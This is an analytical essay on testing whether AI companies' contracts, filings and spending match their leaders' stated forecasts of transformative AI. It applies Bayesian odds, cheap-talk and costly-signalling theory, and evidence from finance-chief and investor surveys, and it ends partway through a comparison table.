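# Checking whether AI companies' behavior fits their stated beliefs about transformative AI

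## What is being checked, and from which documents

A consistency audit is a structured comparison of what an organization says it believes with what it does. Companies that build advanced AI are natural subjects because several of their leaders have said that AI able to transform the economy may arrive within a few years. Such a forecast affects how many years of computing power a company should reserve, how quickly employees should come to own their shares, whether to hire people into jobs that AI might soon do, and how many researchers to put on safety. At its simplest, the audit compares the company's actual contracts, pay packages and staffing plans with those we would expect if its leaders mean what they say.

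Occasionally a company states the belief behind an action. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a group of outside trustees the power to elect most of its board. In explaining why, it wrote that its legal form alone did not feel like enough for the governance problems it foresaw in developing transformative AI. Companies don't explain most of their actions this way, so an outsider has to work out what a belief would imply and then look for evidence of it.

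### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. The term is defined by effect, so a system could fall short of people in some respects and still qualify if enough of the economy reorganized around it. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is defined by ability, as AI that matches people across nearly all mental work. Each company defines AGI in its own way. OpenAI's charter, for example, refers to outperforming people at most economically valuable work, which excludes unpaid work.

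The diffusion lag is the time between a capability existing and its producing large revenue or economic change. The lag exists because hospitals have to approve new tools, firms have to rebuild their procedures, and customers have to learn what to buy. An executive who expects a long lag can therefore predict AGI for 2028 and, without contradiction, expect the economy of 2030 to look much like today's. Such an executive might be sure of AGI by 2028 and still refuse to take on debt that falls due in 2029.

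A timeline is a person's or company's probability distribution over when such AI arrives, though people often give it as one date, which leaves out their uncertainty. Suppose a chief executive thinks there is an even chance of AGI by 2029 and a one-in-four chance that it will not arrive before 2040. "2029" is a fair summary, but it would be reckless to run the company as if that date were certain. A twelve-year office lease fits this executive's beliefs as a hedge, an action that protects the company in case its main expectation is wrong.

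"The company's belief" is also shorthand. Founders, directors, finance staff and researchers hold beliefs, and they need not hold the same ones.

### Truth, sincerity and fit

We can ask whether a forecast such as "AGI by 2028" is true, whether the speaker believes it, and whether the speaker's company acts as a believer would. Public argument about AI companies tends to confuse these questions. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) relays a long-standing charge that Anthropic engages in "doom marketing", meaning that it advertises its products by calling them dangerous. This charge is about whether the company is sincere. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and described his colleagues as sincere. According to Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety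 fears mount*, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Their belief may be mistaken even if Coxon is right that they hold it.

The answer to one of these three questions doesn't settle the others. A founder can believe the forecast, risk the company on it and turn out wrong. Another can privately doubt it and still do everything a believer would do, because investors fund ambitious companies. A sincere believer may be unable to act on the belief, if the landlord offers only ten-year leases or if staff would leave for a rival that pays in the usual way. An outsider can directly observe only whether the company's behavior fits its stated beliefs. That fit is evidence about sincerity, but these cases suggest it is imperfect evidence.

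Checking whether a company acts on its stated beliefs differs from checking whether it keeps its promises. A promise names something the company will do, so the checker needs only the wording and the outcome. A stated belief doesn't commit the company to anything, so the checker has to work out what a company that held it would do. In June 2026, days after starting the process of going public, Anthropic suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that its global peers agreed and enforcement was possible. If this is a promise, it requires almost nothing until those conditions hold, and Anthropic can continue at full speed without breaking it. But as a statement about how dangerous the technology is, it has immediate implications, for instance about how much safety research a company with that view would fund.

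### The companies

Anthropic was founded by a group who left OpenAI. It is a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Under the same filing, directors must also weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026.

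OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and, according to Gizmodo, became a for-profit public benefit corporation in late 2025. A nonprofit still oversees it, and the public cannot buy its shares on an exchange.

Google is a subsidiary of Alphabet. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has no traded shares of its own. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and trains its own AI models. Microsoft sells software and cloud computing, builds AI models, and holds a large stake in OpenAI. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are ordinary business corporations whose shares have traded publicly for years.

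xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of Grok, is now part of the rocket company SpaceX. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, raising $75 billion, a record that Anthropic broke five months later with $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

### The documents and their legal weight

The strongest single document is usually the prospectus, which a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form S-1 before selling shares to the public. It carries weight because, under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue over a false statement of an important fact or an omission that makes the document misleading. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show that they investigated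 with reasonable care.

The SEC's review provides less assurance about a company's disclosures than readers tend to think. WIRED's *OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic* says the SEC must "sign off" on OpenAI's accounting and risk disclosures, but the cover of Anthropic's Form S-1 carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

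Annual and quarterly reports are somewhat weaker. The chief executive and finance chief personally certify them, but an investor who sues over one generally has to prove intent or recklessness.

In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement is not false merely because it turns out wrong. It can be false if the company did not hold it, and misleading if the company left out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would need. A company that writes "we believe" insincerely therefore takes on some legal risk. The natural way to reduce that risk is to write sentences that are hard to contradict. In their letter to investors, on Anthropic's web page for the offering, the founders called AI "one of the most consequential technologies in human history", which does not commit them to a year or a quantity.

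Risk factors, the part of a prospectus that lists what could go wrong, need even more care. An article on the website The State of AI argues that Anthropic could once discuss existential risk (human extinction or a disaster on that scale) with little consequence, and even with some benefit to its brand. The article argues that the prospectus changes this, because the company can be held liable for what it tells investors management believes could go wrong. That seems half right, because shareholders sue over risks a company left out but have little to sue over when a listed risk never happens. Lawyers respond by listing nearly everything, so the presence of a risk on the list is weak evidence of how likely management thinks it is.

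Emphasis and wording may reveal more. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and considerably downplays the danger, trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible. A reader cannot tell from the text whether the founders or their lawyers chose that tone.

Counterparties, the companies on the other side of a contract, sometimes disclose what an AI company does not. Before Anthropic published any accounts, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) assembled a description of the company from filings, court records, company statements and prediction markets. A counterparty's filing carries the same liability as any other, but it may leave out contracts that are important to the AI company. Amazon, which sells Anthropic computing power, reports what matters to Amazon's shareholders, and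 a contract that could bankrupt a young company may be too small to matter to them.

Company posts and interviews are much weaker evidence than the documents above. A deliberate lie to investors can still be fraud wherever an executive tells it, but vague optimism almost never is. Securities rules also limit what a company may say while it prepares to sell shares. Anthropic announced its confidential filing in June 2026 under one such rule, Rule 135, which permits little more than a bare notice. Bland statements or silence in those months are therefore poor evidence of anything. Interviews have one advantage over posts because the interviewer can ask follow-up questions.

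Leaked forecasts come from material that companies prepare for investors and lenders, so public relations shapes them less. They are still sales documents, and they become outdated, but one can check an early projection against the later filing. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* gives a projected operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter of 2026, a margin of roughly 5 percent. Anthropic later reported $974 million, about 74 percent more. The revenue implied by the projection, around $11 billion, was close to the $11.6 billion Anthropic reported. Profit at such a company is small compared with revenue and costs, so a modest error in projecting either can exceed the profit itself. In this one case, projected revenue was more reliable than projected profit.

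Court exhibits are the closest an outsider can get to people's private opinions. They include emails and memos that people wrote to colleagues without expecting them to be published, and witnesses testify about them under oath. But opposing lawyers choose them to win a case, and they may be years old. One source is Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which failed in 2026 because he filed it too late.

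### What Anthropic opened and OpenAI keeps private

Until the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was one of the companies whose finances and governance outsiders could only piece together from incomplete information. AllMind noted that, as of early September, no public document contained audited figures for its growth or margins. The rules of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect directors, were also unclear. AI Lab Watch had objected that Anthropic had not published the details and that stockholders could apparently overrule the trustees.

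Anthropic publicly filed its prospectus on October 26. The document is 335 pages long, including 94 pages of risk factors (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). It reports six quarters of results, with revenue growing from $376 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in mid-2026. For the first time, Anthropic also named its suppliers of computing power and gave a dollar amount for each. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts the fixed commitments to these suppliers with customer contracts that allow many buyers to leave with little or no notice.

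The filing also showed who controls the company. The trustees elect a majority of the board, while a single share belonging to the seven founders carries 50.1 percent of the general vote. Mowshowitz concluded from the terms that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees, something outsiders could only suspect before October.

Parekh points out that some of this had already leaked through drafts and an investor day. The October version left the share price and third-quarter revenue blank. Anthropic had shown investors a revenue figure of $16.8 billion for that quarter and later published $17.0 billion.

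Readers also added up the commitments differently. Kahn put the total for computing at as much as $750 billion, and Parekh put it at about $800 billion. In *Anthropic After the IPO*, Zinner (2026) used the final prospectus in November and put commitments of all kinds at roughly $900 billion. Any figure cited from a prospectus should therefore be given with the version it came from and a definition of what it counts.

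OpenAI confidentially submitted its own draft IPO filing to the SEC in June 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Starts IPO Process With Confidential SEC Filing* notes that the public therefore lacks a revenue breakdown, formal risk factors, and the size and price of any offering. Estrada reported that chief executive Sam Altman has since ruled out a listing in 2026, citing the work that safety requires. A company must publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares, so OpenAI's could stay private well into 2027, or permanently if the company never lists. Finance chief Sarah Friar said in remarks published by Fortune (2026) that OpenAI already measures revenue the way a public company must, but outsiders cannot check this. WIRED also sought public records, but the California attorney general's office refused to release its recent communications with OpenAI.

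Companies publish different amounts, so a comparison that simply counted mismatches between words and deeds would find the most at whichever company publishes the most. Another problem is that the older public companies report a great deal, but about the whole business. For example, Alphabet's annual report does not present DeepMind as a segment with its own results.

### Who uses such checks

Investors are the obvious users. In *Anthropic*, a research note for the data firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) set out what the prospectus would have to show to justify a valuation of $965 billion. An investor mostly wants to know how much money the company has staked on the forecast, and who loses if what it predicts arrives late. Whether the company sincerely believes the forecast matters less to an investor, because a sincere company can still go bankrupt.

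Whether a company's behavior fits its stated beliefs matters more to the SEC, because a company that tells shareholders one thing and plans for another may have misled them. State regulators in California and Delaware are concerned instead with OpenAI's structure and whether it behaves like a company under nonprofit oversight.

Job seekers have more at stake than they may realize. According to The State of AI, Coxon had joined Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. A recruit who accepts shares that vest over several years is also implicitly taking a position on AI timelines.

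Forecasters use the checks to learn about AI itself. Staff at these companies see systems before the public does, so if they make real sacrifices because they expect transformative AI soon, that is some reason for everyone else to expect it sooner. This inference holds only if the staff are sincere and well placed to judge, and an audit of their contracts and pay can test only their sincerity.

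## When an action is evidence of a belief

To judge a company's sincerity from a lease or a pay package, an outsider has to estimate how much more likely the company would be to agree to it if it held its stated belief than if it did not. The ratio of those two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio.

### The odds rule

Odds restate a probability as a comparison, so 50 percent is 1 to 1 and 80 percent is 4 to 1. Written in odds, Bayes' rule is short:

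posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the observer's view before learning of the action, and the posterior odds are the view afterwards.

Suppose an observer thinks a company's leaders are equally likely to have short timelines, meaning they privately expect transformative AI within a few years, or long timelines, meaning they expect it in a few decades. The company then signs a ten-year office lease. The observer thinks a company with short timelines would sign such a lease with probability 0.6, and a company with long timelines with probability 0.8. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.8, or 0.75, so the odds of short timelines fall from 1 to 0.75. Although the lease seems to flatly contradict a forecast of short timelines, it lowers the observer's probability of them by only seven percentage points, from 50 to 43 percent.

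An action that is five times as likely under long timelines lowers the probability much more. The ratio is one fifth, so the odds fall to 0.2 and the probability falls to 17 percent. The result is the same whether the action is common or rare. For example, probabilities of 0.16 under short timelines and 0.8 under long ones give the same result as 0.02 and 0.1.

The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate, so two people can agree completely about what an action shows and still disagree about the company. Someone who was 90 percent sure that the company believed in short timelines starts at odds of 9 to 1, and the same fivefold evidence against this lowers the odds to 1.8 to 1, or 64 percent.

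These probabilities are judgments, because nobody has a sample of AI companies with known private beliefs from which to calculate them. But using the rule at least requires estimating how likely the action would have been if the leaders meant what they said, an estimate that critics tend to leave out.

### When talk carries information

The same rule applies to statements, because they are also actions. Suppose a chief executive predicts AGI by 2028 while raising money. A believer might say this with probability 0.9, and a doubter with probability 0.6, because investors like to hear it. The ratio is 1.5, which raises an observer's probability that the executive is a believer from 50 to 60 percent. A statement against the speaker's interest can be much stronger evidence. If an executive who is raising money says AGI is decades away, and a doubter is eight times as likely as a believer to say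 so, the observer's probability falls from 50 to 11 percent.

Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it does not in itself leave the speaker better or worse off, whether or not it is true. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such statements can still be informative, because listeners act on them and the speaker may care what the listeners do. They imagine a job applicant, Sally, whose ability the employer cannot see. If she would be overwhelmed by a demanding job when her ability is low and bored by an easy one when it is high, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can ask her. If the demanding job pays more and she wants it whatever her ability, her claim to be able gives the employer no information. In an intermediate case, she wants to seem somewhat more able than she is, but not so able that she ends up in a job she cannot do.

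A founder who can take investors' money and face no consequences when the forecast fails is like the Sally who wants the better job regardless. Most founders are probably closer to the in-between case, because they have to go back to the same investors in a year or two, and because money raised on an inflated forecast pays for data centers that may then sit idle.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the in-between case, where the speaker's and listener's interests partly align. The speaker divides the possible truths into ranges and in effect reports only which range the truth is in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an executive privately expects AGI in some number of years between 0 and 20, and investors consider every number equally likely. The executive wants them to believe a date two years sooner than the private estimate, and dislikes a miss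 in either direction equally. Exact claims would not stay credible, because the executive would subtract two years, investors would add them back, and the executive would then subtract more.

An executive who wants investors to believe a date two years earlier than the executive's own estimate can credibly make only two vague claims, "soon" and "later". "Soon" means 0 to 14 years, and investors who hear it act as if it were 7. "Later" means 14 to 20, and they act as if it were 17. An executive whose estimate is 13 would like investors to believe 11, which is closer to 7 than to 17, and so says "soon". An executive whose estimate is 15 would like them to believe 13, which is closer to 17, and so honestly says "later". If the executive wants investors to be off by five years or more, they can't learn anything even from "soon" or "later".

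So a forecast that helps to raise money can still carry information, though less than its wording suggests. From "AGI by 2028", a listener might learn that the speaker has a fairly short timeline, but almost nothing about the year. Farrell and Rabin point out that it can always be rational for everyone to treat talk as noise, in which case nothing is communicated. But they think people who share a language start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

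A second audience can make a speaker more honest. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons 1989) gives the example of a firm that wants bond raters to think it is profitable and its union to think it is not. Neither would believe the firm in private, but in public it has to make the same claim to both. Suppose an AI executive talks to investors and regulators at once. If AGI is near, an honest executive gains 3 units with investors and loses 1 with regulators, who respond with new rules. If AGI is far off, an honest executive loses 1 with investors and gains 3 with regulators. Being honest in public therefore gains the executive 2 units in either case, although in private the executive would sometimes lie to each audience.

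But if admitting that AGI is distant meant losing 5 units with investors, the total in that case would be minus 2 and the public claim would be worthless as well. The argument also requires the temptations to pull in opposite directions. But an executive who thinks new rules would mainly hurt smaller rivals may want both regulators and investors to believe AGI is near.

The law can also penalize false statements. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and claims that can be withheld but not faked at the other. AI companies' forecasts fall at different points on it. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, a company that already reports to the SEC has a defense when investors sue over a forecast if it labeled the forecast as one and attached meaningful warnings, or if the investors cannot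 prove that its executives knew the forecast was false. This protection excludes initial public offerings. Alphabet or Microsoft can therefore publish a forecast with less legal risk than Anthropic would face in its IPO prospectus, where the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare* decision applies even to statements that begin with "we believe".

Companies mostly respond by leaving forecasts out. Amanda Rose, a law professor, told the SEC that excluding public offerings from the legal protection for forecasts stops nearly all public disclosure of management's projections in those offerings. If she is right, a prospectus is about equally likely to omit a date for AGI whatever the founders expect, so the omission is very weak evidence of their beliefs, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

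### When spending carries information

A costly signal is an action that would be too expensive for someone who did not hold the belief. In Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), employers cannot see whether a worker is worth 1 or 2 to them, but they can see schooling. A unit of schooling costs the less productive worker 1 and the more productive worker 0.5. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else, the less productive worker would net only 0.5 with schooling, and so skips it and takes 1. The more productive worker gets the schooling because it nets 1.25. Employers can then tell the two apart, even if the schooling taught nothing.

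If schooling cost both workers the same, they would make the same choice, and that choice would not distinguish them, however expensive schooling was. Likewise, if a company that expects AGI in 2028 and a company that merely expects chatbots to sell well would both build a $50 billion data center, then building one is not evidence of which belief a company holds, despite the price.

A company would give better evidence that it believes in short timelines by giving up something it would keep if it doubted them. Imagine a project that needs another $500 million and will earn $2 billion in eight years, unless AGI arrives first and makes it worthless. For leaders who see a 90 percent chance of AGI within eight years, the project's expected earnings are $200 million, so they should cancel it. For leaders who see a 25 percent chance, the expected earnings are $1.5 billion, so they should continue,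 and cancelling would cost them an expected $1 billion.

Signals also differ in when their costs come due. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, by the political scientist Kai Quek, starts from two kinds of signal that scholars of international relations already recognized. With sunk costs, the signaler pays at once and cannot get the money back. With tied hands, the signaler bears a cost only if it later breaks its word. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied four kinds to AI in 2023. Besides sunk costs and tied hands, it lists installment costs, which come due in the future, and reducible costs, which the signaler bears up front but can earn back. An AI company ties its hands when it publicly promises to test its models before release. But CSET was mainly interested in whether promises and threats are credible, and a credible promise need not be strong evidence about timelines,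 since a company can commit to careful testing while expecting AGI in 2060.

CSET also warns that not all signals are intentional, and Spence noted that people who buy an education need not think of themselves as signaling. Unintentional signals are useful in an audit because a company that cancels a project to save money, with no thought of an audience, has less reason to stage the choice.

### Why one choice cannot reveal the belief alone

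The cancelled project is ambiguous evidence. The company may have run out of cash, or its leaders may believe AGI is far away but care only about next year's results. An action depends on what people believe, want and are able to do, but an outsider sees only the action. Economists call this an identification problem, because several combinations of causes would produce the same data.

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, shows how serious the problem can be even in a simple experiment. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money. The other accepts the split, or rejects it and leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters took this as evidence that people like fairness. Manski imagines six types of proposer, each with one of two goals (selfish, or caring equally about both players) and one of three beliefs about which offers the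 other player will accept. With $100 to divide, one selfish type offers $25 and the other two offer $50. Two of the fair-minded types also offer $50, and the third offers about $67. So four of the six types offer an even split, but two of those four are selfish and expect the other player to reject anything much lower.

Economists usually assume they know what people believe and infer from their choices what they want. An auditor of an AI company does the reverse, assuming that the company wants profit, or safety, or to win a race, and inferring from its actions what it believes. If the assumption about goals is wrong, the conclusion about timelines will be wrong too, and the data may not reveal the error. Manski gives an example of the economists' version of this problem from research on schooling. If young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what a degree will earn them,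 a researcher who assumes they take it into account may wrongly conclude from their choices that they don't care about earnings.

Manski's remedy is to ask people for their probabilities and combine the answers with their choices. This works well for surveys about job security, where respondents gain nothing by skewing their estimates. But a chief executive may be asked about something where a skewed answer is very useful, which brings back the problems of cheap talk. The remedy should work better with anonymous answers from employees, or with memos that executives never expected outsiders to read.

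### A ten-year contract

Belief in short timelines seems easiest to test against long contracts for computing power. Suppose a company agrees to pay the same amount every year for ten years. The sooner its leaders expect transformative AI, the more of that money they should expect to pay after it arrives.

The answer requires a chance of arrival for each year, not just a single date. The simplest assumption is that transformative AI has the same chance of arriving every year until it arrives, which statisticians call a constant hazard. If the median is m years, meaning an even chance of arrival by then, the chance that it has not arrived after t years is 2^(−t/m), which halves every m years. A median of 2 years corresponds to a 29 percent chance of arrival each year, and a median of 20 years to about 3.4 percent.

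A payment due at time t falls after arrival with probability 1 − 2^(−t/m). If the company pays evenly over a contract of T years, the expected share of payments that fall after arrival is the average of this probability from 0 to T. Integrating gives

share after arrival = 1 − [m / (T × ln 2)] × [1 − 2^(−T/m)]

where ln 2 is about 0.693. With m = 2 and T = 10, the first bracket is 0.289 and the second is 0.969. Their product is 0.28, which leaves 72 percent. With m = 20 the brackets are 2.885 and 0.293, and the share is 15 percent.

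| Length of contract | Median 2 years | Median 5 years | Median 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 38% | 18% | 5% |
| 5 years | 52% | 28% | 8% |
| 10 years | 72% | 46% | 15% |

These figures are averages over many possible futures. Even with a median of 2 years, there is a 3 percent chance that AI arrives only after the ten-year contract ends, when all the payments have been made. A constant hazard is also an odd thing to believe, because someone who has already waited five years still expects to wait another two. But the contrast doesn't depend much on that assumption. The share of payments due after AI arrives would be 80 percent for someone certain that it will take exactly two years, and zero for someone certain that it will take exactly twenty.

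If a company with short timelines signs a ten-year contract for computing power, it expects to spend most of the money after AI has transformed the world. Whether the apparent mismatch between the contract and the company's stated timelines is real depends on what computing power will be worth by then.

Suppose the contract costs $1 billion a year. Leaders with a median of 2 years expect to make about 7.2 of the ten payments after arrival. If computing power then sells for three times the contract price, they save $2 billion on each of these payments, or about $14 billion in total. If it sells for 30 percent of the contract price, they waste $0.7 billion on each, or about $5 billion. Ignoring interest and the years before arrival, they should sign if they think the chance of the high price is above about 26 percent. Leaders with a median of 20 years have the same break-even point but less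 than a quarter as much money at stake.

There are good reasons to expect either price. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* describes a market in which supply cannot meet demand and prices have skyrocketed. AI that could do most paid work would presumably increase demand further, since each chip could then do the work of an employee. But Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, observes that the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall after it is first demonstrated, as hardware and algorithms improve. A company locked into old chips at old prices could then be overpaying badly. These claims are compatible, because a given task can get cheaper while people find many more tasks worth paying for.

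A ten-year contract is therefore evidence about two beliefs jointly, when transformative AI will arrive and what chips will be worth then. If the leaders expect a chip shortage, short timelines make a long contract more attractive, so signing one is evidence that they believe in short timelines, contrary to the naive reading. The calculation also leaves out the risk that the company goes bankrupt first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given that risk as a reason to buy less computing power than his own forecast would suggest.

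### Six explanations of a mismatch

A chief executive might publicly predict AGI by 2028 while the company's ten-year plan assumes ordinary growth. There are at least five possible explanations for such a plan besides insincerity, which critics tend to suggest first.

| Explanation | What is going on | Observation that would separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | The leaders do not expect AGI by 2028. | Private messages across the leadership, written when nobody gained from a cautious date, consistently give later ones. |
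| Hedging | They expect it by 2028 and are protecting the company in case they are wrong. | The company has much larger bets that pay off only if AGI comes early, and it cuts back the protection as its leaders grow more confident. |
| Outside constraint | A law, lender, supplier or labor market leaves them no better option. | Companies with quite different forecasts accept the same terms, and this company changes course once it is free to. |
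| Diffusion lag | They expect the capability in 2028 and large economic effects years later. | The company hurries wherever the capability alone matters, such as guarding its models against theft, and is slow only where revenue matters. |
| Different definition | By "AGI" they mean something more modest. | The test they would accept for its arrival describes a system that could exist in 2028 without disturbing the plan. |
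| Many minds in one firm | The person who made the forecast did not write the plan. | The dates differ by department, and plans change when responsibility for them moves. |

All of these except insincerity are compatible with the chief executive believing the forecast. They make the action more probable under the stated belief, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. In the office lease example, suppose there was an even chance that the landlord offered nothing shorter than ten years, in which case any company would take the long lease. Given a free choice, a company with short timelines would take it with probability 0.2, as a hedge, and a company with long timelines would take it with probability 0.6. Averaging the two cases gives 0.6 and 0.8, the figures from the start.

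Suppose the observer now learns that the landlord also offered a three-year lease at the same rent. Lack of choice no longer explains the lease, so the ratio becomes 0.2 to 0.6 and the probability of short timelines falls from 43 percent to 25 percent. If the landlord had offered nothing else, the lease would be no evidence and the probability would return to 50 percent. Asking the landlord which terms were offered could therefore change the estimate more than further argument about the lease would.

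Hedging is probably the easiest excuse to abuse, since a company can call almost any cautious decision a hedge. But a hedge has to protect a larger bet. If all of a company's long-term decisions suit a world without AGI, the company seems to have no bet on AGI to hedge.

Diffusion lag and a different definition are easy to confuse because either would explain a modest revenue forecast. It helps to ask what the leaders think the system will be able to do on its first day. Leaders who expect a lag think it could do nearly any office job but that few offices will be ready to use it, while leaders with a modest definition think it could not do many of those jobs.

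Insincerity is the hardest explanation to rule out. Richards Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a method written for intelligence analysts, warns against dismissing deception just because there is no sign of it, since competent deceivers leave few signs. Likewise, a lack of private messages confirming the forecast is poor evidence that the company is insincere. More than one explanation can also be true. A company that puts advertising in its chatbot might be short of cash, hedging, and run by people who disagree about 2028.

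### Why a match can be weak evidence

When a company that predicts AGI by 2028 buys every chip it can find, the purchases are only weak evidence that it believes its prediction, because a company that expected only a profitable software business would also buy chips. If the probability of buying is 0.95 for a company that believes the prediction and 0.85 for one that expects only the software business, the likelihood ratio is about 1.12. An observer who was 50 percent confident that the company believes its prediction would then move to about 53 percent.

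Heuer gives the example of a fever, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness they have, because so many illnesses cause it. He also considers whether Iraq would retaliate after the US bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993, using evidence he invented for the exercise. Saddam Hussein's public statement on the question is not useful evidence, because he might say the same thing whatever he planned. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are some evidence of retaliation, because these are more likely if an attack is coming.

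Heuer concludes that evidence against a hypothesis deserves more weight than evidence for it, since anyone can make a long list of facts that fit. This advice helps prevent wishful thinking, but it goes too far as a general rule. The cancelled project discussed earlier is strong evidence of a belief in short timelines, because a company that doubted them would have kept the project. The lease fits that belief badly but is only weak evidence against it.

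Adding up many weak matches doesn't help much either. If ten matches each had a ratio of 1.12 and were independent given what the leaders believe, multiplying the ratios would raise an observer's confidence from 50 percent to about 75 percent. But they are rarely independent. A company that has just raised $30 billion will buy chips, hire researchers, rent data centers and open offices abroad because it has the money, so multiplying the ratios would count the same fundraising round repeatedly.

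## How closely words and deeds match in other industries

The lease and chip examples used invented probabilities. Nobody has measured how often AI executives act on their beliefs, but economists have measured this for finance chiefs and private investors. These people had little reason to lie about their forecasts, yet their actions still followed their beliefs quite loosely. Other researchers have studied oil companies, which critics have long accused of saying one thing and doing another.

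### Finance chiefs and their budgets

Every quarter, researchers at Duke University ask the finance chiefs of American companies how much they expect earnings and capital spending to change over the next 12 months. *Expectations and Investment* (Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer, 2016) compares these forecasts with the companies' investment plans and later spending. It uses 56 quarters of averages across all the companies, plus 1,133 responses from 2005 to 2012 matched to individual companies.

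On average across companies, investment plans followed earnings forecasts closely. When expected earnings growth rose by one percentage point, planned investment growth rose by about 0.6 points. The link was much weaker within a single company, where changes in the finance chief's forecast explained only about 10 percent of the variation in investment plans and about 4 percent of the variation in actual spending.

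Averages across hundreds of firms fit better because reasons peculiar to one company roughly cancel out. One firm spends more because a factory roof collapsed, and another spends less because its bank refused a loan. The effects of a recession remain in the average because it makes nearly every finance chief pessimistic at once. An auditor of AI companies has only six to average, and they share many suppliers and investors.

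Plans probably fit forecasts better than spending does, partly because the same person reports the forecast and the plan on the same form. Spending is a harder test because it also depends on builders, suppliers and events during the year.

The study has limits as a guide to AI companies. The forecasts cover only the next year, and the company-level data leave out firms that lost money in the previous year, which would exclude many AI start-ups. Finance chiefs could also expect higher earnings because their companies already plan to invest, rather than the other way round. Gennaioli and colleagues think this unlikely, because new investment rarely raises earnings within a year. They also found that companies planned to invest more when their finance chiefs were optimistic about the whole US economy, and one company's investment plans could hardly cause that optimism.

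Finance chiefs also erred predictably, expecting too much after profitable years and too little after poor ones. *Long Term Expectations and Aggregate Fluctuations*, by Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, reports a similar pattern among stock analysts. Their optimism about long-term profits tends to accompany an investment boom, and disappointing earnings tend to follow one to two years later. So even if heavy spending on data centers convinced us that AI executives believe their forecasts, we should be careful about treating that belief as evidence that the forecasts are right.

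### Investors who barely act on their forecasts

A second study, *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2019), looked at people investing their own money. The fund manager Vanguard surveyed clients every two months from February 2017 to June 2020, and the researchers matched 46,419 responses to the clients' accounts. The average respondent held about $520,000 at Vanguard.

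Investors who expected stocks to return one percentage point more over the next year held only about 0.7 points more of their portfolio in stocks. To see how small this is, we need a benchmark. In a standard model by the economist Robert Merton,

share in stocks = (expected return − safe return) / (risk aversion × variance of returns)

Annual stock returns have a standard deviation of about 20 percent, so the variance is about 0.04. With a realistic risk aversion of 4, the model implies that each extra percentage point of expected return should raise the share in stocks by 1 / (4 × 0.04), or 6.25 points. Someone who expects a return of 10 percent should therefore hold about 31 points more in stocks than someone who expects 5 percent, but the actual difference was 3 to 4 points.

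Part of the shortfall is measurement error, because survey answers capture beliefs only roughly. The researchers elicited the same belief in two ways, which let them correct for some of this error, and the effect rose from 0.7 to about 1.2. Much of the rest seems to come from ordinary friction such as taxes, since the same people followed their beliefs more closely in accounts where selling did not trigger a tax bill. Among investors who traded a lot, logged in at least seven times a month and felt extremely confident, the effect was about 3.6, although that estimate is imprecise.

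The finding about timing is probably the most useful for an audit. Changes in investors' forecasts did little to predict when they would trade, but when they did trade, their forecasts helped predict whether they bought or sold, and how much. By the same logic, the terms of a supply contract that an AI company renegotiated last month are better evidence of what its leaders believe now than the terms of one it signed in 2023 and never revisited.

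Fewer than one in twenty clients answered when Vanguard first contacted them, and those who did were richer and traded more than those who did not. Companies also differ from individuals. They employ people to review contracts, so their inertia is harder to excuse, but they often need a lender, a supplier and a board to agree before they can change anything.

### How much slippage is normal

The two studies become easier to compare if we ask how often the more optimistic forecast goes with the larger action. Suppose we take two surveys from the same company, or two investors, at random. If forecasts and actions follow bell curves with a correlation of r, the answer is

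1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

which is 50 percent when the two are unrelated and 100 percent when they move together perfectly. The correlations below are approximate, derived from the published results.

| Forecast and action | Correlation | More optimistic forecast goes with larger action |
|---|---|---|
| All finance chiefs averaged: earnings forecast and planned investment | 0.8 | 80% |
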